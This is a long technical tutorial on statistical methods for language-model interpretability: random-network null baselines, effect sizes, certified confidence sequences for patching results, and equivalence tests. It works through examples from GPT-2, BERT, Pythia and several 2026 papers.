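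### Turning a baseline into a test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole analysis on a set of altered networks and comparing the results with those from the real one. It lists several ways to make the alteration, which suit different questions:

| Null | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all weights | Architecture and input text | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
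| Randomise the layers but keep the embeddings | Trained token vectors | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| Reinitialise one block | The rest of the trained network | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotate the activations at random | All distances and angles between them | Is the finding specific to particular neurons? |
| Shuffle the labels | The network and its activations | Could the method reach this score with no real relationship to find? |
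| Use an early checkpoint | Whatever the network learned first | Did the finding appear only later in training? |

Let B be the number of altered networks, or of shuffles. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + number of altered networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were another draw from the same set as the B randomised ones, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1 / (B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 draws it is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 draws it is 1/101, or 0.0099.

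The paper points out that 20 draws are therefore enough for significance at 0.05, which is true for a single test. But a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of 0.0042 or less, which takes at least 239 draws. The same correction for the 24,576 features of the autoencoder in the previous section would take nearly 500,000 draws.

The paper also states that no dead salmon artefacts can remain if the null randomises all weights. This is slightly overstated, because an untrained network would still pass the test up to 5% of the time, and more often if a researcher tried every layer and reported the best result.

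The same runs provide an effect size, which is the real network's score minus the average score of the altered ones. To compare different kinds of score, researchers can divide this difference by the standard deviation of the altered networks' scores, which gives Z. The p-value depends only on the real network's rank, so with 100 altered networks it is 0.0099 whether the real network beats the best of them by 0.1 points or by 30.

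### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks in each case.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe for sentiment on each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews, and did the same for 100 versions of BERT with all weights random. Every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than the random networks at the 0.05 level, meaning that at each layer at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one or better. The gap between the trained and random networks did widen in the later layers, so BERT may well represent sentiment there in a way that this test was too weak to detect.

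The second experiment used a probe to predict the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. The trained model's effects were large compared with always guessing the most common tag, but much smaller compared with random networks, which only the middle layers significantly outperformed. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Random layers keep words recognisable, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can usually predict the tag by recognising the word.

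The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had reported that probes can read locations from language models. For this test, the researchers trained a regression to predict latitude and longitude from the activations for each place name. Here the null kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them.

The embeddings alone gave an R squared of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference had a Z of about 25. The researchers conclude that the model eventually encodes spatial information beyond what the embeddings contain.

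A Z of 25 measures the gain only in units of the spread among random networks. If 100 random networks all have nearly the same R squared, even a tiny gain will be many standard deviations. The paper calls the improvement slight and does not state it in R squared, but its other figures allow a guess. The embeddings beat random guessing by about 0.45 with a Z of about 100, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0045. If the networks with random layers varied just as much, a Z of 25 would be a gain of about 0.11, or about 0.06 if they varied half as much. Testing more place names would probably raise Z by making each network's R squared less noisy, without making the model any better at geography.

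This experiment also shows how much the choice of null matters. At the input, before any layer has run, the trained model and the null are identical because they share the same embeddings. The R squared of 0.45 is about 100 standard deviations above guessing but exactly equal to the null's. The first comparison shows that the embeddings contain information about places, and the second shows that the layers have not yet added any.

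### Nulls that are too easy or too hard

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls beating a randomised network "a low bar". Training changes almost everything about a network, so hardly anyone would expect a trained network to score exactly like a random one, and Meehl's complaint about the nil null applies again. If a probe predicts parts of speech better from a trained BERT than from a fully random one, training has made them easier to read from the network. This does not show that any particular layer computes them or that the model uses them. Several incompatible explanations may also beat the same null.

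Other nulls are too hard to beat. Applying the same random rotation to all activations cannot change an ordinary linear probe's score, because the probe's weights can rotate with them. A researcher using this null would never find a significant result, even for a property that the network represents perfectly. The rotation is a sensible null only for claims about individual neurons. A null that keeps the embeddings can also be too hard to beat. If a layer reads a property from the embeddings, uses it and passes it on unchanged, a probe may score no higher there than in a random layer, even though the layer's use of the property was learned.

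Full randomisation is also a poor null for measures that depend on the network's behaviour. GPT-2 small with random weights would not prefer "Mary" to "John" in either the clean or the corrupted run, so the normalised recovery from a patch would be meaningless. If faithfulness were measured as a distance, nearly any circuit would appear highly faithful, because the circuit and the model would both score about zero. Heap and colleagues met a similar problem when measuring how much of the model's performance remains after its activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They report that this measure makes sense only for the trained model. Random circuits from the trained network avoid the problem because that network still has the behaviour being explained.

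A network with "random weights" can be the network before training, or one whose weights are drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights. Heap and colleagues found that the second kind resembled the trained model more closely. They suspect that the size of the weights matters because it controls how activations grow from layer to layer. A researcher who compares a trained network with its own starting point may therefore partly be measuring a difference in scale.

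As with random circuits, being free to choose the null leaves room for p-hacking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report which null they chose, but fixing the choice in advance would be safer. The null should keep as much of the network as possible while removing the claimed mechanism. For the claim that Pythia's layers build a map of the world, that means keeping the embeddings and randomising the layers, as in the third experiment.

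The paper also argues that many of the improvements in interpretability so far, including random baselines and limits on how flexible a probe may be, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the view that the field needs better methods instead of more statistics. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. Compute is rarely an obstacle for other work, since shuffling labels, rotating activations and reinitialising a single block don't require retraining the language model.

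## Effect sizes with intervals

Once a baseline sets the zero point, a researcher can say how far above it a result lies. Supporters of estimation think a study should report this distance instead of whether the result is significant. They want to know how large the effect is in units a reader can use, how precisely the study measured it, and which inputs and interventions it covers. They also choose sample sizes to get an interval of a target width, rather than to reach a target power as significance testers do.

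*PatchLens* (2026), which includes a user study of an interpretability tool for non-experts, reports effect sizes with 95% intervals. It treats no p-value threshold as decisive and does not claim that any result shows the tools are equally good.

### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. It is a nearly linear function of the sum of the components' outputs, so a head that adds 1 logit in favour of "Mary" raises the difference by about 1 whatever the other heads do. The effect of the same contribution on a probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to only 1.5% but a probability of 27% to 73%.

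Measuring effects in probabilities can miss some components. Zhang and Nanda looked for a head in GPT-2 small that makes the right name less likely. In their corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The head's effect was −0.022, just short of their cut-off of −0.027, so they missed it. They found it when they measured the same patches by logit difference.

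The unit also affected their results on where GPT-2 XL, a larger model, recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Earlier researchers had argued that the model recalls them at the last token of the subject's name. The feed-forward blocks' total effect at that token was 4.33 times their effect at the middle tokens of the name when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference.

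One problem with logit differences is that a patch can score well by damaging the model. In the patching example from the first section, the logit difference was 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. A patch that destroyed the model's ability to tell the names apart would bring the difference to 0, a recovery of (0 + 3.5) / 7 = 0.50. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the two answers separately to catch this.

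A logit difference also leaves out every token except the two being compared. With a difference of 3.56, the right name could have a probability of 49%, or only 0.5% if other tokens have nearly all the probability. For such cases, *Beyond Patching* (2026) also uses the difference between the two answers' probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) recommends probabilities for comparing models too, because the logits of different models are often on different scales.

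Accuracy is the easiest unit to understand, but it is coarse. If a model always outputs its most probable token, an intervention changes the text only when it makes another token the most probable. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), 1,126 of 1,164 effects on the text of the language model Qwen3-1.7B were exactly zero. The paper attributes these zeros to rounding, since the intervention was usually too weak to change the most probable token. An interval from 0 to 0 would misleadingly look like a very precise finding of no effect.

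The best unit for an effect size depends on the claim. Logits are suited to dividing credit among components, while accuracy or probability shows whether the behaviour changed noticeably. Computing the effect in several units takes little extra work once the model has run.

### Standardised units

Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. This helps when the raw unit means nothing to a reader. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives language models feedback that rewards one internal state or another, and reads the result with a probe whose output has no natural scale. It reports d with the standard error

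SE = √((n₁ + n₀) / (n₁ × n₀) + d² / (2 × (n₁ + n₀))),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of sentences in the two conditions. With 100 sentences in each and d = 0.25, the standard error is 0.14 and the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.53. *PatchLens* had four measures of user experience on unrelated scales, and used Cliff's delta for all of them. This is the chance that a random user of one tool scores higher than a random user of the other, minus the chance of scoring lower.

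The weakness of d is that it depends on the spread of the data as well as on the effect. In the invented ablation example, the logit difference fell by 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.80, so d was 0.25. If the researcher had used prompts from a single template, the standard deviation might have been only 0.20. The same fall would then give a d of 1.0, although the head contributes no more than before.

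For proportions, *In-Context Neurofeedback* uses Cohen's h, which is 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% gives an h of 0.20, and a rise from 90% to 95% gives 0.19. The first rise removes a fifth of the errors and the second removes half, so readers need the percentages as well as h.

Zhang and Nanda also use a standardised cut-off. They count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, so each head's result depends on the others. If one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads restores 15% of the behaviour, another restores all of it, and the rest do nothing, the cut-off is about 18% and the 15% head goes undetected. If the stronger head restored only 30%, the cut-off would fall to about 6% and the 15% head would pass. The Z of the previous section has a similar weakness, since it can be huge merely because randomised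 networks hardly differ from one another.

It is usually better to report the raw effect and the standard deviation separately. Readers can then calculate d themselves, but they cannot recover the raw effect from d alone.

### An interval for a stated target

Asiaee developed Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) to put intervals around the results of patching, ablation and similar experiments. The researcher begins by writing down the estimand,

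θ = average of Y(X, I),

where X is an input from a stated distribution, I is an intervention from a stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For patching, Y is the normalised recovery, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. For a simplified copy of a network, the researcher averages a measure of disagreement with the original and subtracts it from 1 to get the fidelity.

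The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With n independent runs and a confidence level of 1 − δ, the half-width is

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

so a half-width of ε takes n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs. At 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is 3.69. A half-width of 0.01 therefore takes 3.69 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 runs, while 0.05 takes only 738. The formula holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, but it is wasteful when the scores hardly vary. If their standard deviation were 0.1, an ordinary interval based on the normal distribution would reach a half-width of 0.01 with about 380 runs.

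### Checking before the runs are finished

Both calculations assume that the researcher fixes n in advance. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at that one sample size. Computing a new interval every hundred runs raises the chance that at least one of them misses, and a researcher who stops as soon as the lower limit passes 0.90 is especially likely to stop on an interval that lies entirely above the true value. In the repeated-checking simulation by Patra and Jha, a procedure based on e-values kept the false alarm rate at 2.2%.

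A confidence sequence solves the problem for intervals. It gives an interval for every sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted error among the checks, so that the check after run n gets

δₙ = 6δ / (π² × n²).

These shares add up to δ, so the chance of a miss at any point is at most δ. Replacing δ with δₙ in Hoeffding's formula gives the half-width. At 2,000 runs, the half-width grows from 0.030 to 0.070, and reaching a half-width of 0.01 takes about 139,000 runs instead of 18,400.

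Betting brings the cost down. The method resembles the e-values of an earlier section, except that the researcher places a separate series of bets against every possible value m of the true average. Each series starts with $1, and after n runs it has grown or shrunk to

(1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)) dollars.

The stake λ for each run depends only on earlier results and stays between −0.5 and 0.5. If m is the true average, every bet is fair, so the money again has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The 95% confidence sequence therefore contains the values of m for which the money is below $20.

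Suppose every run scores 0.97. Against m = 0.90, the largest stake multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 1.035 per run, so the money passes $20 after 88 runs. Ruling out m = 0.96 takes about 600 runs. If the scores varied a lot, losses would offset many of the gains and ruling out either value would take longer, so the method saves the most runs when scores are consistent. Asiaee also simulated 500 evaluations, checking every 10 runs and using a rule for stopping early. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of the evaluations, and the Hoeffding intervals contained it in all of them.

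CIF also lets researchers run interventions that seem to cause failures more often. They give each of those runs less weight, so they still estimate the same quantity. This did not save runs in Asiaee's comparison. Showing that a poor simplification had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 118 runs with sampling directed at past failures and 88 with plain random sampling. Certifying a good simplification took a median of 3,800 runs with directed sampling and 1,217 with random sampling. These medians are rough because each method was run with only five seeds.

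### The certified circuits in GPT-2 small

Asiaee applied CIF to circuits of different sizes for the indirect object task, patching their heads from clean runs into corrupted ones. The table gives the average recovery and the number of runs before the lower limit passed 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads | Average recovery | Runs to certify 0.90 (Hoeffding) | Runs to certify 0.90 (betting) | Runs to certify 0.95 (betting) |
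|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 runs, the betting intervals had half-widths of about 0.005, with lower limits of 0.953 for the 7-head circuit and 0.966 for the 13-head circuit. The 3-head circuit contains only the name movers, and the ten extra heads in the 13-head circuit raise recovery by just 0.008. The intervals for these two circuits overlap slightly, so they are not enough to tell whether the gain is real. Running both circuits on the same prompts and averaging the differences would be a more sensitive comparison. CIF includes a comparison of this kind, but Asiaee does not report it for these circuits.

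The 0.964 for the three name movers shows that the information needed to choose the right name passes through these heads, but other heads may have produced that information. The restored outputs come from a clean run in which every earlier head also worked normally, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching a late component can restore a behaviour for this reason alone.

Asiaee reports no random sets of heads for GPT-2 small, so the results lack the baseline the previous section recommended. Such a baseline is easy to add. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies heads that let a cue in the prompt sway a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Patching eight random heads recovered 0.02 to 0.05 on average, though one of 30 random sets reached 0.29 in Gemma-2-2B. If random heads recovered as little on the indirect object task, a recovery of 0.96 would be impressive. But these figures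 come from other models and another task, so someone would have to run the control on GPT-2 small.

### How the interventions change the result

Asiaee included a random baseline in an experiment on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Simplified copies of the network kept 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. In each trial, Asiaee replaced some of the internal values in both the original and a copy with values from another image, then checked whether the two networks still predicted the same digit. Fidelity is the share of trials in which they agreed.

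| Simplified network | Each value swapped with probability 0.1 | Each value swapped with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Replaces removed units with a learned approximation | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeps random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With a swap probability of 0.1, about 26 of the 256 values come from the other image, and even the random choice of units passed the 0.90 threshold after 249 runs. A certificate at 0.90 therefore doesn't show that the units were well chosen. With a probability of 0.5, half the values come from the other image, and none of the three choices of units comes near 0.90. The swap probability is part of the estimand, so neither column is the correct one.

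Some differences between methods were too small for the data to support. At the higher swap probability, the learned approximation beat the random units by an estimated 0.033 on the same trials. The Hoeffding interval, with a half-width of 0.067, included zero, but the betting interval, with a half-width of 0.016, did not. Whether the data support this difference depends on which interval the researcher uses.

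With 128 units, the copy that kept the most variable units scored 0.493 and the learned approximation scored 0.483. The interval around each score had a half-width of 0.046, far too wide to rank the two. At the lower swap probability, the approximation scored higher, at 0.956 compared with 0.917.

The definition of agreement also affects measured fidelity, at least for severe interventions. At a swap probability of 0.5, one network's fidelity was 0.674 when Asiaee counted matching predictions and 0.578 when he compared the full output probabilities. The intervals for the two measures did not overlap at that swap probability, but they did at 0.2 or below.

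### What clipping hides

CIF's guarantees hold only for scores with known limits, so it clips recovery to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping also changes the quantity being estimated. If a patch recovers 50% on half the prompts and 150% on the rest, the average recovery is 100%, but the clipped average is 75%.

Clipping distorts averages most near the ends of the scale. If a set of heads has an average recovery of 0, and its recovery on individual prompts is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, clipping the negative values to 0 raises the average to 0.04. A head that consistently harms the behaviour also scores 0 instead of a negative number. At the other end, a circuit whose recovery varies by the same amount around 1 gets a clipped average of 0.96. Asiaee's circuits score about that, so we can't tell from the certificates whether they recover about 96% on every prompt or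 vary around full recovery.

Asiaee argues that clipping is often acceptable because extreme values may come from interventions that put the network in an unnatural state. Without clipping, a few prompts can dominate an average. When Miller and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the indirect object circuit prompt by prompt, some scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. But an explanation may be failing on those same prompts. Reporting the share of scores clipped at each end would at least show how common extreme scores are.

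Values above 1 can also reveal a problem with the method. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in activation space so that copying it from one run to another changes the model's answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that copying such a direction often changes the answer more than copying the entire internal state does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying a direction trained on film reviews moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the whole review did.

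Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state has an effect of 1 and the part along a sentiment direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. The effect of 3 does not mean that the direction isolates sentiment better than the full state does. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, and when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input instead, most of the excess disappeared. Clipping the scale at 1 turns an effect of 3 into 1, which looks like a perfect result.

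### Intervals as sets of tests

A defender of significance tests can object that intervals are tests in another form. Patra and Jha explain that a 95% interval built from a family of tests at the 0.05 level contains exactly the values those tests do not reject. In the ablation example, the interval for the fall in the logit difference ran from 0.04 to 0.36, so the tests would reject falls of 0 and 0.40 but not a fall of 0.10. Betting sequences make the connection explicit, since the researcher bets against every candidate value. Certifying a recovery above 0.90 is also a test, whose null hypothesis is a recovery of 0.90 or less.

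The objection is correct, so the disagreement is partly about reporting. Reporting still matters, because an interval gives the results of all the tests at once. With a lower limit of 0.966, the 13-head circuit is good enough for someone who needs a recovery of 0.95 but not for someone who needs 0.98, and neither of them could learn this from a bare certificate at 0.90.

Selection causes problems for intervals as well as tests. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 medical trials in which 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time when the p-value was between 0.001 and 0.05. Coverage also drops when a researcher scans many heads and reports the best one. Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this increases the half-width of a fixed-sample Hoeffding interval at 2,000 runs from 0.030 to 0.047.

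### Comparing effect sizes across studies

Another objection is that an effect size depends on how the measurement is made as well as on the network. Suppose a feature's activation at a single token is 0.25 standard deviations higher in true statements than in false ones. If all the variation is noise that is independent across tokens, averaging over 16 tokens divides the standard deviation by 4 and raises Cohen's d to 1.0. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the real gain would be smaller, but a study that averages over tokens will still tend to report larger standardised effects than one that does not. A probe with 70% accuracy on one token may be better evidence about that token than a probe with 85% accuracy on a whole response.

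Patching involves similar choices. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL together, the largest effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the blocks' separate effects. How they corrupted the prompt mattered even more, as adding random noise to the name of a landmark gave peaks two to five times as high as replacing it with another landmark. An interval around any of these numbers would be valid for its own set-up but would not cover the differences between set-ups.

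It is therefore risky to rank circuits or features by effect sizes from different papers. To compare two circuits, a researcher should rerun both on the same prompts, with the same corruption, pooling and unit, and report an interval for the difference between their effect sizes.

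## Equivalence tests: showing that an effect is too small to matter

When researchers compare a circuit with the whole model, they usually hope to find almost no difference. Other claims also depend on an effect being small, such as the claim that a head plays no part in a task, or that a language model cannot report what happens inside it.

A non-significant result is weak evidence that an effect is too small to matter, because an imprecise study tends to produce one whatever the true effect is. In the invented example from the earlier sections, ablating a head (head A) on 100 prompts lowered the logit difference by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.08. Suppose that ablating another head, head B, on 100 prompts lowers it by 0.05, with the same standard error. The p-value for head B is 0.53, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, so the data are compatible with an effect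 as large as the 0.20 estimated for head A. Using more prompts would not make non-significance a good test for negligible effects, because with enough prompts almost any component has a significant effect.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test turns the null hypothesis round, so that the researcher has to reject the claim that the effect is large. Patra and Jha credit the standard version, the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), to Schuirmann (1987), and cite a 2017 tutorial by Lakens as a practical guide. It has four steps:

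1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin Δ, which is the smallest effect size of interest.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the effect is Δ or more, using z = (Δ − estimate) / SE.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the effect is −Δ or less, using z = (estimate + Δ) / SE.
4. Declare equivalence if both tests reject at the chosen level. The p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two.

With a margin of 0.10 logits, about 3% of GPT-2 small's usual score on the indirect object task, the two z values for head B are 0.63 and 1.88, and their p-values are 0.27 and 0.03. The larger p-value is 0.27, so the data do not show that the head's effect is negligible. With 1,600 prompts and the same mean and spread, the standard error would be 0.02 and the larger p-value would be 0.006.

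The procedure needs no correction for running two tests. If the true effect is Δ or more, the first null hypothesis is true, and the first test rejects it at most 5% of the time. The same holds for the second test if the true effect is −Δ or less. Declaring equivalence requires both tests to reject, so the chance of declaring it wrongly is at most 5%.

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate. Imprecise data widen the interval, which makes it harder to show that an effect is small. With 100 prompts, the interval extends 0.13 logits on each side of the estimate, which is more than the margin, so no result could have shown equivalence. Even if head B's true effect were zero, the researcher would need about 550 prompts for 80% power.

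The minimum-effect test is the mirror image. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is no larger than Δ, so rejecting it shows that the effect is big enough to matter. Patra and Jha describe five patterns that can arise when researchers combine these tests with an ordinary test against zero. Here they are for four invented heads, with a margin of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.80:

| Head | Prompts | Mean fall | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
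|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.33 | yes | Has an effect, but it may be negligible |
| B | 100 | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 | no | Inconclusive |
| B | 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | yes | Has an effect, and it is negligible |
| C | 1,600 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | no | Any effect is negligible |
| D | 1,600 | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.23 | yes | Has an effect large enough to matter |

Head A's effect differed significantly from zero (p = 0.01), but its minimum-effect test gives p = 0.11. With 1,600 prompts, head B's effect differs significantly from zero and also passes the equivalence test. Both results can hold because an effect can be nonzero and still be smaller than the margin. The minimum-effect test avoids much of Meehl's objection, because adding prompts helps a component pass only if its true effect exceeds the margin.

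### Testing what is left after removing a circuit

The same reversal works for the claim that the rest of the model carries no relevant information once the circuit is removed. The independence test of Shi and colleagues has exact independence as its null hypothesis, so the induction circuit could pass it with just 40 sequences. Reversing the null hypothesis first requires a measure of dependence with an understandable scale. The simplest is the correlation between the full model's scores and those of the remainder, the part that still runs after the circuit is knocked out.

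Suppose the researcher decides beforehand that a correlation between −0.10 and 0.10 is negligible, since the remainder's scores would then account for at most 1% of the variance in the model's. The null hypothesis is that the correlation lies outside this range. If the observed correlation is 0.03, the result depends on the number of sequences:

| Sequences | 90% interval for the correlation | Within ±0.10? |
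|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.24 to 0.29 | no |
| 2,000 | −0.01 to 0.07 | yes |

If the true correlation were zero, about 850 sequences would give the equivalence test 80% power.

A correlation misses nonlinear dependence and may reflect something irrelevant to the task. For the indirect object task, the researcher could instead measure how often the remainder ranks the right name above the wrong one. If it did so on 50.4% of 10,000 prompts, the 90% interval would run from 49.6% to 51.2%, which is within 2 percentage points of chance. This would show that the remainder cannot do the task, although its activations might still contain the answer in a form that doesn't show in its output.

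### Can language models detect changes to their own activations?

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) applied equivalence testing to a claim about self-knowledge. Ferrara altered a value inside a language model while it processed a benchmark question, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. Each altered run had a matching sham run, in which nothing was altered. The score was the AUROC, here the probability that the model reports a change more strongly in the altered run than in the sham run, with ties counted as half.

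Over 11,216 pairs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The 95% interval for d′, a related measure that is zero at chance, was 0.0017 to 0.0062. The models' ability to detect the changes would therefore have been statistically significant in an ordinary test, although they output "yes" only about 16 more times in the altered runs than in the sham runs.

Ferrara fixed no margin in advance, and calculated the smallest one that the data exclude:

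smallest excluded margin = (AUROC − 0.5) + 1.645 × SE.

At the 0.05 level, the data exclude an advantage of 0.11 percentage points but not one of 0.10 points (p = 0.081). Ferrara argues that no monitoring scheme could use such a weak signal, because an advantage of 0.1 points would mean only one more correctly ordered pair in a thousand.

An equivalence result is informative only if the method would have detected a real ability. Ferrara checked this by training one of the models to report such changes. The trained model then classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly.

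The bound rests on only two of the study's eight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which supplied all 11,216 pairs. A smaller test included all eight, but with only 10 to 88 pairs for each of the other six. In that test, Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered "no" and Mistral-7B almost always "yes", and answers that hardly vary make the interval very narrow. If the models had answered by tossing a coin, 11,216 pairs would have excluded only advantages of about half a percentage point or more. The bound also covers only the yes-or-no answers. In the smaller test, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in its "no" answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

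One scoring choice affects the result far more than sampling error does. The main analysis drops pairs with unreadable answers, which were more common after an alteration. When Ferrara counted those answers as reporting no change, d′ fell from 0.004 to −0.122, roughly 2 percentage points of AUROC below chance. The result would then no longer support equivalence to chance within 0.11 points, but it would still support the claim that the models do no better than chance, which needs only one of the two one-sided tests.

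### Is a linear probe enough?

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, used a fixed margin to compare a linear probe with a probe whose extra layer can detect nonlinear patterns. Both predict where a language model's next-token predictions will be worse than its confidence suggests. Each probe's score is the correlation between its output and the model's error, after controlling for the model's confidence and the size of the model's activations.

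Across ten models, the average scores of the two probes were equivalent within a margin of 0.03. Carmichael had found that switching among a model's three best layers changed the score by at most 0.015, and set the margin at twice that. This comparison shows how much the score depends on the fairly arbitrary choice of layer, but it doesn't show that a difference of 0.03 is unimportant.

Carmichael does not explain the doubling, though it can decide the result. In a comparison of eight models, the two-layer probe scored 0.016 lower on average, and the equivalence test gave p = 0.025. That average difference would have fallen outside the undoubled margin of 0.015. Calculating back from the p-value gives a 90% interval of about −0.027 to −0.005, which excludes zero, so the two-layer probe was significantly worse as well as equivalent.

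The result also depended on the training settings, which were similar for both probes in the equivalence test. When Carmichael tuned the two-layer probe for each model, it beat the linear probe in all 11 comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.067, and in eight of them by more than 0.03. The equivalence result therefore applies to an untuned two-layer probe, and is poor evidence that a linear probe can read everything a nonlinear one can.

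### Do two autoencoders reconstruct activations equally well?

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, built a variant of the sparse autoencoder that also models how features influence one another. They wanted to show that this addition did not make it worse at reconstructing activations than two standard designs, ReLU and TopK. They took 100 samples per method, set a margin of 0.001 in reconstruction loss, and reported that all the 90% intervals lay within this margin. They gave no reason for the margin, which is about a tenth of the loss.

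The result is also hard to reconcile with the mean losses in the main text, which are 0.0110 for ReLU, 0.0097 for TopK and 0.0108 for the new method. TopK's loss is 0.0013 lower than ReLU's and 0.0011 lower than the new method's, so a 90% interval centred on either difference could not lie within ±0.001. On these means, only ReLU and the new method could be equivalent at this margin. The test may have used different runs, but Song and colleagues do not say so.

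### Three ways to choose a margin

The main objection to equivalence tests is that the margin is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object task scored 0.46 logits below the full model. With enough prompts, it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.50 logits but fail one with a margin of 0.40. Bayesian researchers face the same problem when they define a region of practical equivalence.

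One way to set the margin is by practical consequences. Patra and Jha give the example of a school district that will not pay for a reading app unless it raises scores by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Similarly, someone who wants to delete a head to save computation can set the margin at the loss of accuracy they are willing to accept. Carmichael could have used the study's own categories, which treat a score of 0.15 or less as a lost signal and 0.21 or more as a healthy one. A difference of less than 0.06 cannot move a model from one category to the other. By that standard, even the tuned two-layer probe's average gain of about 0.04 would be negligible.

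A margin based on a decision is the most convincing kind, but many claims about mechanisms don't inform any decision. Small effects can also add up. Wang and colleagues left 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads out of their circuit. If each contributed 0.02 logits, every one would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, but together they could account for 2.36 logits, or two thirds of the behaviour. A researcher has to ablate all the omitted heads together to claim that none of them matter.

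The researcher could also ablate a few hundred random directions in activation space and set the margin at the 95th percentile of their effect sizes. Passing the test would then mean that the component matters no more than most random directions do. This avoids choosing a number of logits by hand, and suits claims that a component is unexceptional. But the component's effect could still be large in absolute terms, because random directions may matter a good deal.

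The result also depends on how the researcher summarises the spread. For the sets of random heads in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a margin based on the highest recovery would be more than five times as wide as one based on the average.

Noisy measurements are another problem because they widen the margin. Suppose the true effects of random components have a standard deviation of 0.02 logits, and the researcher measures each with a standard error of 0.08. The observed effects will have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a margin of two standard deviations would be about 0.16 logits instead of 0.04. Measuring the random components carelessly would therefore make equivalence easier to show. The researcher should measure them on many prompts and fix the margin before testing the component of interest.

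The remaining option is to report the smallest margin that the data exclude, as Ferrara did. This is more useful than reporting no significant difference, because readers can compare the excluded margin with whatever margin they consider reasonable. Zhang and Yang (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* for planned tests of AI systems that grade research proposals. They tested whether giving an old and a new version of each grader the same background facts would close the gap between their scores. The gap changed by 0.060 standard deviations (95% interval −0.039 to 0.158), and the data excluded changes of 0.143 or more.

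### Why an excluded margin does not establish equivalence

Every dataset excludes some margin. For an estimate on either side of zero, the smallest is

|estimate| + 1.645 × SE.

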